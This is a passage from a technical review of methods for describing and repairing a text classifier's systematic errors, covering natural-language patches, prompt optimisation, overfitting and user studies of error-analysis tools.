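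This approach could replace the evaluator's loose reading of a description with a boundary learned from people's answers. However, the uncertainty here is about whether a comment belongs to the slice, and the original classifier can still be right about a comment that clearly belongs.

*Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (2024) describes earlier work that starts from the classifier's confident predictions instead of its known errors. An algorithm generates readable rules that approximate when the classifier is confident, and crowd workers look for texts that break them. At the newspaper, a rule might be "If the headline names a club, the article is about sport", and a report on a club's takeover would break it. Unlike DISCERN, this method could uncover a systematic error missing from the validation set.

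### A fairer comparison

None of these experiments tests whether a written description helps find confident errors that uncertainty sampling misses in a text classifier. A suitable test would start with a fully trained classifier and give every selection rule the same number of labels, counting any used to find the clusters. It would compare selection by description with random selection, least-confidence selection, and selection by similarity to example texts. The last comparison would measure what the description adds beyond the examples.

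It should also include a rule that combines both signals, such as using half the labels on the texts the classifier is least confident about in the whole pool and half on confident predictions that match a description. The developer could first label a few matching texts for each description to check for excess errors, then use the remaining labels on the descriptions where they appear.

Experiments should report confident errors separately, using texts that played no part in finding the clusters. Suppose the original classifier makes 80 errors on 1,000 test articles, 20 of them with a confidence above 0.9. Choosing the texts with the lowest confidence corrects 30 of the other 60 errors and none of the confident ones, while the combined rule corrects 12 of the other errors and 14 of the confident ones. If neither rule causes new errors, accuracy rises by 3.0 percentage points with the first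 and 2.6 with the second, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would choose the rule that corrects no confident errors.

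## Repairs in which the classifier is given the description

A developer can also give the description to the classifier itself, without collecting or generating examples of the error. The classifier then has to determine which texts the description applies to and how to label them.

### Patches with a condition and a consequence

In *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022) trained a network to accept corrections of the form "If c, then q". The condition c is a description, and the consequence q gives either a hint about the text, as in "If food is described as bomb, then food is good", or the label. The newspaper's patch might give the label: "If the article is about the business side of sport, then the label is Business".

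The network has a gate, which estimates the probability g(x, c) that the condition is true of text x, and an interpreter, which predicts a label I(x, q) from the text and the consequence. It combines them with the original prediction f(x):

new prediction = g(x, c) · I(x, q) + [1 − g(x, c)] · f(x).

Suppose the newspaper's classifier gives an article about a club takeover a probability of 0.2 for Business, and the gate gives a probability of 0.9 that the patch applies. The patch's consequence is the label Business, so I is 1 for Business, and the new probability is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92. But if the gate wrongly gives 0.6 for an ordinary match report that had a probability of 0.05 for Business, the patch raises it to 0.62 and causes a new error. With several patches, the network uses only the one with the highest gate value.

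Murty and colleagues trained the gate and interpreter on synthetic examples made from templates. Many contain invented words such as "wug", which means something good in some examples and something bad in others, so the network has to read the patch to find the right label. On a test with invented words, accuracy was 59.9% without patches and 100% with them. The test isolates the effect of the patch unusually well, because nothing else in the input reveals what the word means.

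For the real data, the researchers read 10 to 20 errors per dataset and wrote the patches themselves. In the task in the table's last row, the network decides whether two people in a text are married.

| Test set | Original network | After patch training, no patches | With patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews with the word "star" | 93.1 | 93.6 | 94.5 |
| Yelp reviews with slang | 89.1 | 88.6 | 93.2 |
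| Clothing reviews | 89.6 | 88.9 | 90.1 |
| Married couples (F1 score) | 65.5 | 61.4 | 72.9 |

The middle column shows that the gains did not come from the synthetic training. Another comparison used fixed search-and-replace rules. Replacing slang like "bomb" with its meaning raised accuracy on the slang reviews to 91.9%, but lowered it from 100% to 88.1% on sentences that used the same words literally. The patched network still classified all of the literal sentences correctly.

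Murty and colleagues then fine-tuned the original network on labelled examples until it did as well as the patched one. This took more than 100 examples for the star reviews and the married couples, but only 16 for the slang reviews, where fine-tuning also lowered accuracy on the literal sentences. As in the labelling experiments, these counts leave out the labels needed to find the errors. At the star reviews' error rate of 6.4%, finding 10 to 20 errors takes roughly 150 to 300 labels.

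The gate is the weakest part of the method. When the researchers applied the seven marriage patches one at a time, only one raised F1 above that of the original network, and four lowered it below the 61.4 of the network without patches. A patch applied alone often fired on texts it didn't fit. When all seven were available, a better-fitting patch usually had a higher gate value and was chosen instead. Even then, the chosen patch fit the text in only 42.9% of the cases where the prediction changed, and in 72.3% of those where it changed to the correct label, so some of the corrections came from patches that didn't fit.

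### A person's words as a guide to reweighting

*Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) works with images and uses a description during training instead of at prediction time. A user sees correctly classified and misclassified images from one class side by side, and completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it". CLIP, a network that places images and text in a shared embedding space, finds the validation images that match the phrase. The user then sees a score for how well the phrase separates errors from correct predictions, and can try another phrase.

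The phrase splits the class's training images into a matching set D₁ and a non-matching set D₂. Clarify retrains the network's last layer to minimise

max( average loss on D₁, average loss on D₂ ).

Ordinary training can leave a network performing badly on a small set, because that set contributes little to the average loss. Here the worse of the two sets determines the loss, so it cannot be lowered by doing well on only one set. The newspaper could split its Business articles by whether the headline names a club, but it would need an evaluator or text embeddings instead of CLIP.

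Twenty-six people without expertise in machine learning used Clarify on Waterbirds and CelebA, for an average of 2.7 minutes per dataset.

| Training | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.4 | 96.0 | 31.1 | 95.4 |
| Ordinary, balanced classes | 48.6 | 95.2 | 65.8 | 93.4 |
| Clarify, average participant | 69.8 | 84.1 | 83.7 | 93.2 |
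| Clarify, best participant | 82.5 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 92.9 |
| Group labels for every image (Group DRO) | 81.3 | 88.1 | 89.2 | 91.8 |

The CelebA result is strong, since the average participant's phrase gained 18 points over balancing the classes, with almost no loss of average accuracy. On Waterbirds, the worst group gained 6 points but average accuracy fell by 12, a trade-off many developers would refuse.

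These figures use each participant's best phrase, which Lee and colleagues chose by worst-group accuracy. A real user couldn't do that without the group labels that Clarify is meant to replace. The chosen phrases also include "red" for Waterbirds and "smiles" and "glasses" for CelebA, which don't name the known shortcuts. So part of the gain may come from trying several splits and keeping the one that happened to score best.

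A comparison on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, gives better evidence that the choice of words matters. The researchers used Clarify themselves and found 31 failing groups, such as sliding doors on cars. Retraining raised average accuracy in these groups from 21.1% to 28.7% and lowered overall accuracy by 0.2 points. When they retrained with keywords from an automatic method instead, accuracy in the groups those keywords picked out fell from 45.2% to 44.3%. The automatic keywords often just described the class, such as "goat" for a bighorn sheep. But the two sets of groups started from very different accuracies. The researchers also chose the 31 groups for failing on the same validation images they used to measure improvement, so some of the gain could be regression to the mean.

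### Prompts edited from summaries of errors

When Murty and colleagues simply put their patches in front of the input, their language model, T5, often copied the label from the patch whether or not the patch's condition was true. Later language models follow instructions much better, and many developers now use one as the classifier, with a prompt that explains the labels. Adding a sentence to the prompt can be enough to repair such a classifier.

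Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, automated this with a method called ProTeGi:

1. Run the current prompt on a batch of 64 labelled texts and collect the errors.
2. Show a language model four of the errors at a time and ask for four reasons why the prompt could have caused them.
3. For each reason, ask the model to rewrite the prompt so as to fix the problem, then make two paraphrases of the result.
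4. Estimate the score of a sample of these candidates on training texts, keep the best four, and repeat for six rounds.

The reasons in step 2 describe a flaw in the prompt rather than a property of the texts. Pryzant and colleagues call them gradients, by analogy with the numerical signals that adjust a network's weights. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that such methods often improve performance, but that the analogy doesn't accurately explain how they behave.

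Suppose the newspaper now uses a language model with the prompt "File the article under World, Sport, Business or Science". In a batch of 50 articles it gets four wrong, three of which are about the business of sport. The model that edits the prompt writes that the prompt has no rule for articles about a sports organisation's money, and proposes two additions. Edit A is "Articles about the ownership or finances of a sports club belong under Business". Edit B is "Articles that mention a transfer fee or a sponsor belong under Business". The editing model also paraphrases the original prompt, then tests the original, the paraphrase and the two edited versions on 500 new articles.

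| Prompt | Correct in the batch of 50 | Errors fixed, new articles | Correct answers broken, new articles | Accuracy, new articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46 | – | – | 92.0% |
| Paraphrase | 46 | 2 | 2 | 92.0% |
| Edit A | 49 | 13 | 3 | 94.0% |
| Edit B | 49 | 13 | 12 | 92.2% |

Both edits correct the same three errors in the batch, so the batch gives no reason to prefer one over the other. On the new articles, Edit B misfiles transfer reports that belong under Sport and loses almost all of its benefit.

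*Verbalized Machine Learning* (Xiao, Bamler and colleagues, 2024) treats the prompt as the classifier's parameters. After each batch of ten examples, a second language model receives the current prompt, the classifier's predictions and the correct answers, and writes the next prompt. The basic procedure has no step that rejects a bad rewrite. In a toy task with two groups of points on a plane, the first rewrite gave a perfect rule, a dividing line at x = 0. The second model's output described this rule as simple and accurate, but the model kept rewriting it and eventually produced a deep decision tree. On X-ray images, the learned prompts reached 74% accuracy, compared with 48% for a prompt containing the examples. For text classification, the paper compares the method with another prompt optimiser only qualitatively, on sorting first names into male and female.

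*GEPA* (2025) describes a widely used successor. According to *MEMO* (2026), GEPA writes a new prompt from feedback on the old one and keeps it only if it scores higher on a small batch. GEPA also records which prompt does best on each example, and chooses the next prompt to edit from those that do best on at least one example. A prompt that fixes a rare kind of error can therefore remain a candidate even if its average score is lower.

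### Whether the summary matters or only the search

An optimiser that tries dozens of prompts and keeps the best would usually improve the score even if its summaries of the errors were useless. ProTeGi's examples show that the summaries can be badly wrong. In one, the task was to detect attempts to break a chatbot's rules, and the missed message asked for common child grooming techniques, supposedly for a school project. The model's explanation was that the prompt focused too narrowly on attempts to break the rules. The edited prompt asked whether a message was related to child grooming, which is a different task. Selection should discard an edit like that, so a good final score doesn't show that the summaries were accurate. *Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?* (2024) also reports that invalid reflections on errors and unsuitable rewrites can occur together.

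Pryzant and colleagues controlled for the number of attempts by comparing ProTeGi with an equal number of undirected rewrites. In their main experiment, ProTeGi's F1 scores were 3.9% higher on average. A larger comparison, with 12 trials per method, gave these accuracies:

| Task | ProTeGi | Undirected rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Sarcasm (Arabic) | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Attempts to break a chatbot's rules | 0.81 | 0.76 |
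| False political statements | 0.64 | 0.62 |

This is decent evidence that directed edits beat undirected ones, since the reported standard errors are all below one point. But the undirected method only paraphrases the prompt, so it can't add a new rule. ProTeGi's rewriting step also receives the classifier's errors as well as the summary, so the advantage could come from having the errors, or from being free to change the prompt's meaning, rather than from the summary. A better control would give the rewriting model the same errors with no summary, or with a summary of unrelated errors.

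Xiao and colleagues come close to the first of these. They compared a version in which a model wrote a separate critique and then used it to update the prompt with a version that did everything in one call. The single-call version learned faster and reached a lower loss, so a separate critique wasn't necessary. However, the task was fitting a straight line to numbers, and the model may still describe the errors within a single call.

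In a broader comparison, Cui, Xue and colleagues (2026, *From Errors to Rules*) tested several optimisers on eight text-classification benchmarks, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the classifier. Their own method, ERGO, shows a model the classifier's errors and correct predictions from a batch, asks it which labels the classifier confuses and why, and has it rewrite the prompt with explicit rules.

| Method | TREC | 20 Newsgroups | Average of eight |
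|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty random labelled examples | 87.8 | 69.9 | 85.6 |
| Twenty varied labelled examples | 89.3 | 70.8 | 85.6 |
| APE (best of five instructions) | 86.8 | 67.7 | 82.2 |
| DSPy (search over instructions and examples) | 84.6 | 69.2 | 85.7 |
| GEPA | 85.3 | 68.7 | 85.4 |
| ERGO | 90.0 | 66.8 | 85.6 |

On average, rules written from errors did no better than twenty random examples pasted into the prompt, which require no optimisation. Similarly, examples alone produced most of the gain in the retraining experiments.

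Results differed between tasks in ways the averages don't show. TREC classes questions about companies and other organisations as "human beings", a convention that the label names don't reveal. In one run, ERGO was given a single misclassified question about a Japanese electronics company and generated a rule that organisations belong in that class. Cui and colleagues credit this rule with fixing more than 25 test questions. A one-sentence rule works well here because the errors come from one missing fact about the labels. On 20 Newsgroups, where errors are spread over many overlapping topics, the rules did worse than examples. Even on TREC, ERGO beat varied examples by only 0.7 points.

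*Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) also suggests that wording is only part of the repair. Across eight set-ups, GEPA's search over the prompt text closed a median of 35% of the performance gap under study. Adding labelled examples to the prompt and calibrating the output probabilities raised this to 66%. *U4RASD at KnowledgeGraphEval-2026* (2026) used GEPA to classify relations in Arabic text and reached an accuracy of 54%, but claimed no improvement because nobody had recorded the starting score.

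### Overfitting to the batch

Small batches make it easy to choose a prompt that was merely lucky. If a prompt has a true accuracy of 85%, its measured accuracy on 35 random texts has a standard error of

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 35) ≈ 0.06.

If ten equally good prompts are each scored on a different set of 35 texts, the highest-scoring prompt will appear about nine points more accurate than it is. Cui and colleagues found that DSPy, which scores candidates on batches of this size, overestimated test accuracy by up to 14 points. Scoring every candidate on the full validation set, as ERGO does, reduces the overestimate.

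More rounds can make overfitting worse. ProTeGi's test scores peaked after about three rounds on all four tasks, and further editing didn't help.

Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, measured how much of the accuracy gain is lost on new texts. They had GPT-5 edit prompts for two smaller models on five benchmarks. Across 17 runs that returned an edited prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the validation texts and 5.2 points on separate test texts. The gap was much larger on the task of deciding whether evidence counts as hearsay under US law, where GPT-4.1 Mini gained 20 points on 25 validation texts but only 2 on 49 test texts. GPT-4o-mini gained 12 points on the validation texts and lost 2 on the test texts.

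In a diagnostic run, they also gave GPT-5 the test examples as feedback, and accuracy was 95.3% instead of 73.4%. A prompt can evidently store the answers to particular texts, as an overtrained network can.

### Texts that were right before the repair

In the hearsay experiment, the new prompt fixed seven of GPT-4.1 Mini's answers and broke six, so the 2-point gain came from one more correct answer. For GPT-4o-mini, the prompt fixed eight answers and broke nine, changing a third of all outcomes but leaving only one fewer correct answer.

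An accurate classifier has many more correct answers to lose than errors to fix. Let a be its accuracy, r the share of errors that an edit fixes, and b the share of correct answers that it breaks (which *Learning from Prompt itself* (2026) calls drift). The change in accuracy is

(1 − a) · r − a · b,

which is positive only if r / b > a / (1 − a). At the newspaper's 92%, an edit has to fix errors at more than 11.5 times the rate at which it breaks correct answers. Edit A fixed 32.5% of the errors and broke 0.65% of the correct answers, a ratio of 50. For Edit B the ratio was 12.5, barely enough.

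*StraGo* (2024) reports results on multiple-choice medical questions, where the initial prompt scored 77.8%. To improve on that accuracy, the share of errors fixed must be more than 3.5 times the share of correct answers broken. ProTeGi fixed 90 errors (34.6%) and broke 95 correct answers (10.4%), a ratio of 3.3, so accuracy fell slightly. StraGo, which also learns from correctly answered questions, fixed only 70 errors but broke 41 correct answers, a ratio of 6.0, and accuracy rose by about 2.5 points.

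ERGO includes correct predictions for the same reason. According to Cui and colleagues, without them the model writes rules that are too general and cause errors on cases the prompt already handled correctly. Mitra and Mahmud tried telling GPT-5 which texts its previous edit had fixed and which it had broken. In an exploratory test on hearsay, this reduced the number of changed outcomes on the feedback texts by about 40%, with similar net gains, but it didn't improve test accuracy.

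Patches did much less damage than these prompt edits, at least when the gate worked. On restaurant reviews, Murty and colleagues' network kept 99.4% of its predictions where the patch didn't apply. The tasks and models are too different for a direct comparison, but the gate is a plausible reason, since an added line in a prompt can affect every text. A developer with a prompted classifier could imitate the gate by having an evaluator check each text against the description and using the edited prompt only for those that match. Damage to other texts would then be limited to those the evaluator matched by mistake. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends a simpler safeguard, running every new prompt on a full regression test suite before deploying it.

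## Studies of people who use the descriptions

A developer may simply read a description and decide what to do next, so it matters how well people understand it. One common measure is simulatability, a person's ability to predict a model's behaviour after seeing an explanation of it. If f(x) is the label that a classifier gives to text x, the explanation's contribution is

P(person predicts f(x) with the explanation) − P(person predicts f(x) without it).

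Menon and Srivastava relate their own user study of DISCERN to this idea, although their participants had a different task.

### Recognising texts from a failing cluster

Twenty-four workers on Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies, saw either example texts from a failing cluster or DISCERN's description of it. In each task, they then judged six new texts. Workers who had seen the examples decided whether each text shared their characteristics, and those who had seen the description decided whether each text fitted it. Some of the new texts came from the cluster, and the others were distractors from outside it, chosen for having a high BERTScore (a similarity measure based on word embeddings) with at least one text in the cluster.

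| | Exemplars | Descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 62.5% | 79.2% |
| Time taken | 185 seconds | 177 seconds |
| Helpfulness rating | 3.00 | 3.83 |

Menon and Srivastava claim in their abstract that users interpret errors over 25% more effectively with descriptions. This is the relative increase from 62.5% to 79.2%, a difference of 16.7 percentage points. Workers with descriptions were also eight seconds (about 4%) faster. Menon and Srivastava mark only the difference in helpfulness as statistically significant, and only marginally (p < 0.1).

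How strong the accuracy result is depends on the number of answers, which the paper doesn't give. Any multiple of 24 answers per condition would fit the percentages. There would be 72 if half the workers saw each kind of explanation and completed one task each. There would be 24 if, for example, only two of each worker's six texts counted. These are rough 95% intervals for both cases:

| Answers per condition | Correct with exemplars | Correct with descriptions | Difference, points |
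|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 45 (51% to 73%) | 57 (68% to 87%) | 2 to 31 |
| 24 | 15 (43% to 79%) | 19 (60% to 91%) | −9 to 42 |

A simple test of the difference with 72 answers gives p ≈ 0.03, which Menon and Srivastava would presumably have marked as significant. Perhaps they had fewer answers or compared the workers' averages. Either way, the true intervals are probably wider, because answers from the same worker tend to be alike.

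The texts also came from only one or two failing clusters per dataset, so the study tested three to six descriptions in all. One unusually good description could account for much of the difference, and recruiting more workers would not solve this problem.

The distractors may have favoured the descriptions too. Menon and Srivastava chose distractors that resemble the exemplars, and a worker who sees only exemplars probably judges a new text by how much it resembles them. DISCERN's refinement loop, by contrast, rewrites descriptions to exclude texts outside the cluster. Choosing similar distractors was reasonable, because random ones would have made the task too easy, but the advantage of descriptions might be smaller on an ordinary mix of texts. The study also had no group that saw both exemplars and a description, though most developers would have both.

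### Recognising texts and predicting errors

Recognising a text from a failing cluster is not the same as predicting that the classifier will get it wrong. In an earlier example, the newspaper's classifier misfiled the 30 sport-business articles whose headlines name a club and got the other 20 right. It also misfiled 5% of the other Business articles. Suppose a worker judges equal numbers of sport-business articles and other Business articles, and applies one of two descriptions perfectly:

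| Description | Correct about cluster membership | Correct about the classifier's errors |
|---|---|---|
| About the business side of sport | 100% | 77.5% |
| Headline names a sports club | 80% | 97.5% |

The broad description would do better in DISCERN's study, although the description about headlines predicts errors much better. In a test of simulatability, the worker would instead predict the label the classifier gives each article.

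### Forming hypotheses from exemplars

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) checked whether people's beliefs about a model's errors were correct. The model was a network that detects objects in photographs. Fifteen computer-science students with some experience of machine learning each looked at 12 groups of 20 images, with the network's errors outlined in red. For each group, they described where they thought the network did badly.

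Some of the groups came from two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, which cluster images using the network's errors as well as embeddings. The remaining groups were random selections of errors, like those a developer might see without such a tool.

To check a hypothesis, Johnson and colleagues found new images that matched it and calculated

gap = accuracy on all images of the object − accuracy on the matching images.

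A hypothesis counted as correct if the gap in accuracy was more than 20 points. For the newspaper's Business articles, accuracy is 84% overall and 40% on articles about the business side of sport, so a hypothesis describing that 44-point gap would count as correct. The students wrote 180 hypotheses, of which 136 had enough matching images to check.

| Source of the images | Correct hypotheses | Images matching the hypothesis, out of 20 |
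|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Even with Domino, about a quarter of the hypotheses were wrong.

Hypotheses that fitted more of the displayed images were no more likely to be correct (rank correlation 0.06). Of the hypotheses that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses based on the two algorithms.

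Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms pick out the errors within a group and leave out the correct predictions. Suppose the newspaper's classifier misfiles 20 of 300 football reports, an error rate of 7%. If an algorithm shows the editor only those 20 together, the description "The article is about football" fits every one, even though the classifier does slightly better on football than on average.

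DISCERN is less exposed to this problem because it forms its clusters without using the errors, so the clusters also contain texts the classifier got right. Rajani and colleagues guarded against the problem in SEAL by measuring accuracy on all the texts that matched each label.

The students also disagreed with each other. Three students saw each group of images, and all three wrote equivalent hypotheses for only 25% of the groups from the two algorithms. For 30% of the groups, they wrote three different hypotheses. A written description gives everyone on a team the same starting point, although they may still disagree about which texts it covers.

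Several students wanted to see more than 20 images, and one wanted to retrieve others from the dataset to test a hypothesis. Users can quickly test a hypothesis in a similar way with Clarify's score for each phrase, but DISCERN's match rates would be less useful for this.

### Searching for failures with a language model

*Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) presents AdaTest, a tool that lets a person use a language model to find a classifier's failures. The person starts with a few test sentences on one topic and the correct output for each. GPT-3 generates many similar sentences, and AdaTest runs them through the classifier and lists the most likely failures first. The person keeps the valid ones and sorts them into topics, and AdaTest gives some of them to GPT-3 as examples for the next round.

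In one session, a participant started from "I didn't think the pizza was any good", which a sentiment classifier rated as positive with probability 0. By repeatedly choosing among GPT-3's variations, they reached a similar sentence about eggs that the classifier rated as positive with probability 0.94.

Ribeiro and Lundberg compared AdaTest with CheckList, a tool for writing tests from templates. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) had already reported a two-hour study of CheckList with 18 participants, in which those who used it wrote many more tests in the same time than those who didn't.

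In the AdaTest study, ten people with a background in machine learning tested a commercial sentiment classifier and a text-completion model. They had eight minutes for each combination of model, topic and tool. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList, and the advantage held for both models.

Another 24 people without technical training looked for harmless political comments that a toxicity classifier wrongly flagged. They found about ten times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with an interface where they wrote every comment themselves. They always used AdaTest second, so practice may explain part of the increase. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice accounts for a factor of 2.5 at most.

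Half the participants were progressive and half conservative, and each tested comments from both sides. Other people who held the relevant political view then judged whether they could appropriately post the comments themselves. They accepted comments about twice as often when the tester shared their view. A language model can help people find more failures, but the tester still needs to know the correct label.

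No group in AdaTest's main results received a description of a failing cluster, so those results concern suggested examples. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdaTest++, a version that gives descriptions a larger role by letting people ask the language model in words for the tests they want.

The researchers first watched six experts on algorithmic bias use the tool. One expert found that a sentiment classifier labeled a sentence about a friend's wedding "positive", even though the speaker wasn't invited. The expert guessed that the classifier fails when the first half of a sentence is positive and the second half is negative. Another expert formed a similar hypothesis from a sentence about an employee who tries hard but is always late. The researchers turned the experts' requests into templates that less experienced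 users could use to test such guesses on new sentences.

Six practitioners from a technology company then used AdaTest++ for half an hour each. Three tested a sentiment classifier and three a question-answering system. They found 0.83 failures per minute on average, but there was no comparison group. This is how they found them:

| Source of the test | Failures per person, sentiment classifier | Failures per person, question answering |
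|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 5.6 | 7.3 |
| Variations on existing tests | 11.6 | 5.0 |
| Template requests in words | 10.1 | 7.3 |

Requests in words produced 37% of the failures in both tasks, so people could use such requests after a short introduction. The table doesn't show whether words or examples work better, because participants chose the method themselves and may have spent more time on one than the other.

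*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) applies the same approach to images. The user describes a group of images in words, the tool retrieves matching photographs from a large collection, and the user marks which ones the model got right.

### Repairs with repeated testing

AdaTest also has a repair loop, in which the developer retrains the classifier on the failures and then searches for new ones. The second search matters because retraining can teach the classifier a new shortcut. Ribeiro and Lundberg give the example of a sentiment classifier that labelled neutral statements about immigration as negative. After retraining, it often labelled strongly positive or negative statements about immigration as neutral. Further tests exposed this problem, and another round of retraining corrected it.

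They tested the loop on six failing topics in each of two tasks, duplicate questions and sentiment. For comparison, they retrained the same networks on examples from CheckList's templates. They then measured accuracy on the original validation data and on a harder dataset from another source.

| Test data | Original network | After CheckList examples | After AdaTest's loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate questions, validation | 91.9 | 91.0 | 91.1 |
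| Duplicate questions, harder dataset | 44.4 | 32.9 | 53.8 |
| Sentiment, validation | 76.8 | 76.3 | 75.8 |
| Sentiment, harder dataset | 62.0 | 63.0 | 67.0 |

AdaTest's loop of testing and retraining gave clearly better results on the harder datasets but slightly lowered performance on the validation data. Networks retrained on only the first round of AdaTest examples often got worse on other topics, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from testing again after retraining.

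A case study with a real development team comes closest to the newspaper editor's situation. The team was building a classifier that detects tasks in emails and meeting notes, and had already searched for failures with CheckList and generated extra training data with GPT-3. After a five-minute demonstration of AdaTest, two members tested the classifier for an hour, and one of them then ran the repair loop for about three hours.

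On two datasets from sources the team hadn't used for training, the F1 scores were 51.4 and 54.4 for the original classifier, 65.6 and 66.0 with the team's own GPT-3 data, and 77.3 and 76.5 with the AdaTest data. These are large improvements, but they come from one team, whose members already knew many of the classifier's weaknesses when they started using AdaTest. The results also don't show what a written description would have added.

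### Fluent descriptions that are wrong

Developers can waste effort on a repair if the explanation behind it sounds right but is wrong. Participants in Johnson and colleagues' study found PlaneSpot's groups much easier to describe than random errors (p < 0.0001), but their hypotheses were not significantly more likely to be correct. The higher helpfulness rating in DISCERN's study is therefore weak evidence that the descriptions were accurate.

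Using AdaTest, the task-detection team also found failures of kinds that they had already tested for and wrongly believed they had fixed.

None of these studies gave people a fluent but wrong description to see whether they would reject it. In DISCERN's study, the descriptions were supposed to fit, so trusting them was a good strategy. Suppose a new study includes as many wrong descriptions as right ones, and developers can accept or reject them:

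| What developers see | Accept right descriptions | Accept wrong descriptions | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 90% | 70% | 60% |
| Description and test results | 80% | 20% | 80% |

A study that includes only correct descriptions would favour people who accept most descriptions, even if they also accept most of the wrong ones. Studies should therefore report the acceptance rates for correct and wrong descriptions separately. Better language models may write fewer wrong descriptions, but those that remain could be just as convincing.

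Johnson and colleagues suggest showing users examples that contradict their hypothesis, because existing tools mostly retrieve examples similar to those that support it. For the hypothesis "The article is about the business side of sport", the newspaper's tool could show the twenty matching articles that the classifier filed correctly. An editor who sees that none of their headlines names a club might then find the better description.

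### Tools in use

Working developers also use error-analysis tools, though feedback from users is a different kind of evidence from claims by the tools' makers. *Azimuth* (Gauthier-Melançon, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool from the software company ServiceNow for analysing text classifiers. The tool tags texts by fixed rules, such as "few words" or "no verb", and shows the classifier's accuracy for each tag. Word clouds show which words most influenced right and wrong predictions, but the tool doesn't write descriptions in sentences.

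Feedback from interviews with people who build AI systems changed the tool's design. An early version let users explore individual texts but gave too little guidance on what to do next, so the team added a summary page with warnings. Users could also select texts by any bar of a confidence histogram, but they either couldn't decide which bar to choose or chose at random, so the team replaced this with a single confidence threshold. The interviews are good evidence about what makes such a tool hard to use, but they didn't measure whether people found or fixed more errors.

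The evidence that Azimuth finds errors comes from a case study by its developers, Gauthier-Melançon and colleagues. They applied it to a classifier that sorts requests into 150 categories, with an extra category for anything else. The classifier's accuracy was 94% overall but about 10% worse on texts without a verb, and typing errors changed its predictions about a quarter of the time. They also found 43 wrong labels in the data. They recommended cleaning the data and adding examples, but did not report repairing the classifier.

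*CLEAR* (2025) describes a tool that reports a system's recurring problems in ordinary language. A language model evaluates and comments on each of the system's answers. The tool then groups recurring complaints into a list of issues and counts how often each occurs. Developers can use a dashboard to see the answers that have a given issue.

Users can let the judge find issues on its own, suggest some to look for, or restrict it to a fixed list. A fixed list makes versions easier to compare but can miss new problems, as could the predefined features that researchers used before they described errors in sentences.

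The developers presented CLEAR at the AAAI conference in January 2026, with a user case study and demonstrations on maths problems and on questions answered from retrieved documents. They argue that CLEAR, unlike a single score, shows why one system is better than another. That claim depends on the judge's accuracy, because a mistaken comment can lead CLEAR to report an issue that doesn't exist. Someone using CLEAR on an ordinary text classifier could check the judge's comments against the correct labels.

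As in manual analysis, an issue's frequency isn't an error rate, because it leaves out the similar texts that the system got right.

### What a study of repair would measure

To find out whether descriptions help developers repair classifiers, a study would have to give developers a classifier, a fixed budget of time and labels, and freedom to choose the repair. The researchers could randomly assign them to four groups:

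- a list of errors in random order;
- exemplars from the failing clusters;
- the same exemplars with accurate descriptions;
- the same exemplars with plausible descriptions that name the wrong cause.

Comparing the second and third groups would show what an accurate description adds to exemplars. The fourth group would show how much harm a wrong description does. The classifier should be fully trained and make some systematic errors whose causes the researchers have already confirmed by editing texts.

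The main outcome would be the error rate on new texts from the slices where the classifier fails. The researchers should also count how many correct predictions on other texts each repair turns into errors, and record the time and labels used. Before starting work, each developer should state the suspected cause and how confident they are in it. The researchers could then tell whether a repair failed because the diagnosis was wrong or because the fix was poor despite a correct diagnosis.

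Such a study would need many more people than DISCERN's. Suppose repairs reduce the slice's error rate by amounts that vary between developers with a standard deviation of 15 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups at the usual 5% level, the researchers would need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15² / 10² ≈ 35

developers in each group. Four groups would require 140 people, and at three hours each, as in the AdaTest case study, they would work 420 hours in total. Having each developer repair several classifiers under different conditions would reduce the number of people needed, and would also make the result less dependent on a single classifier.
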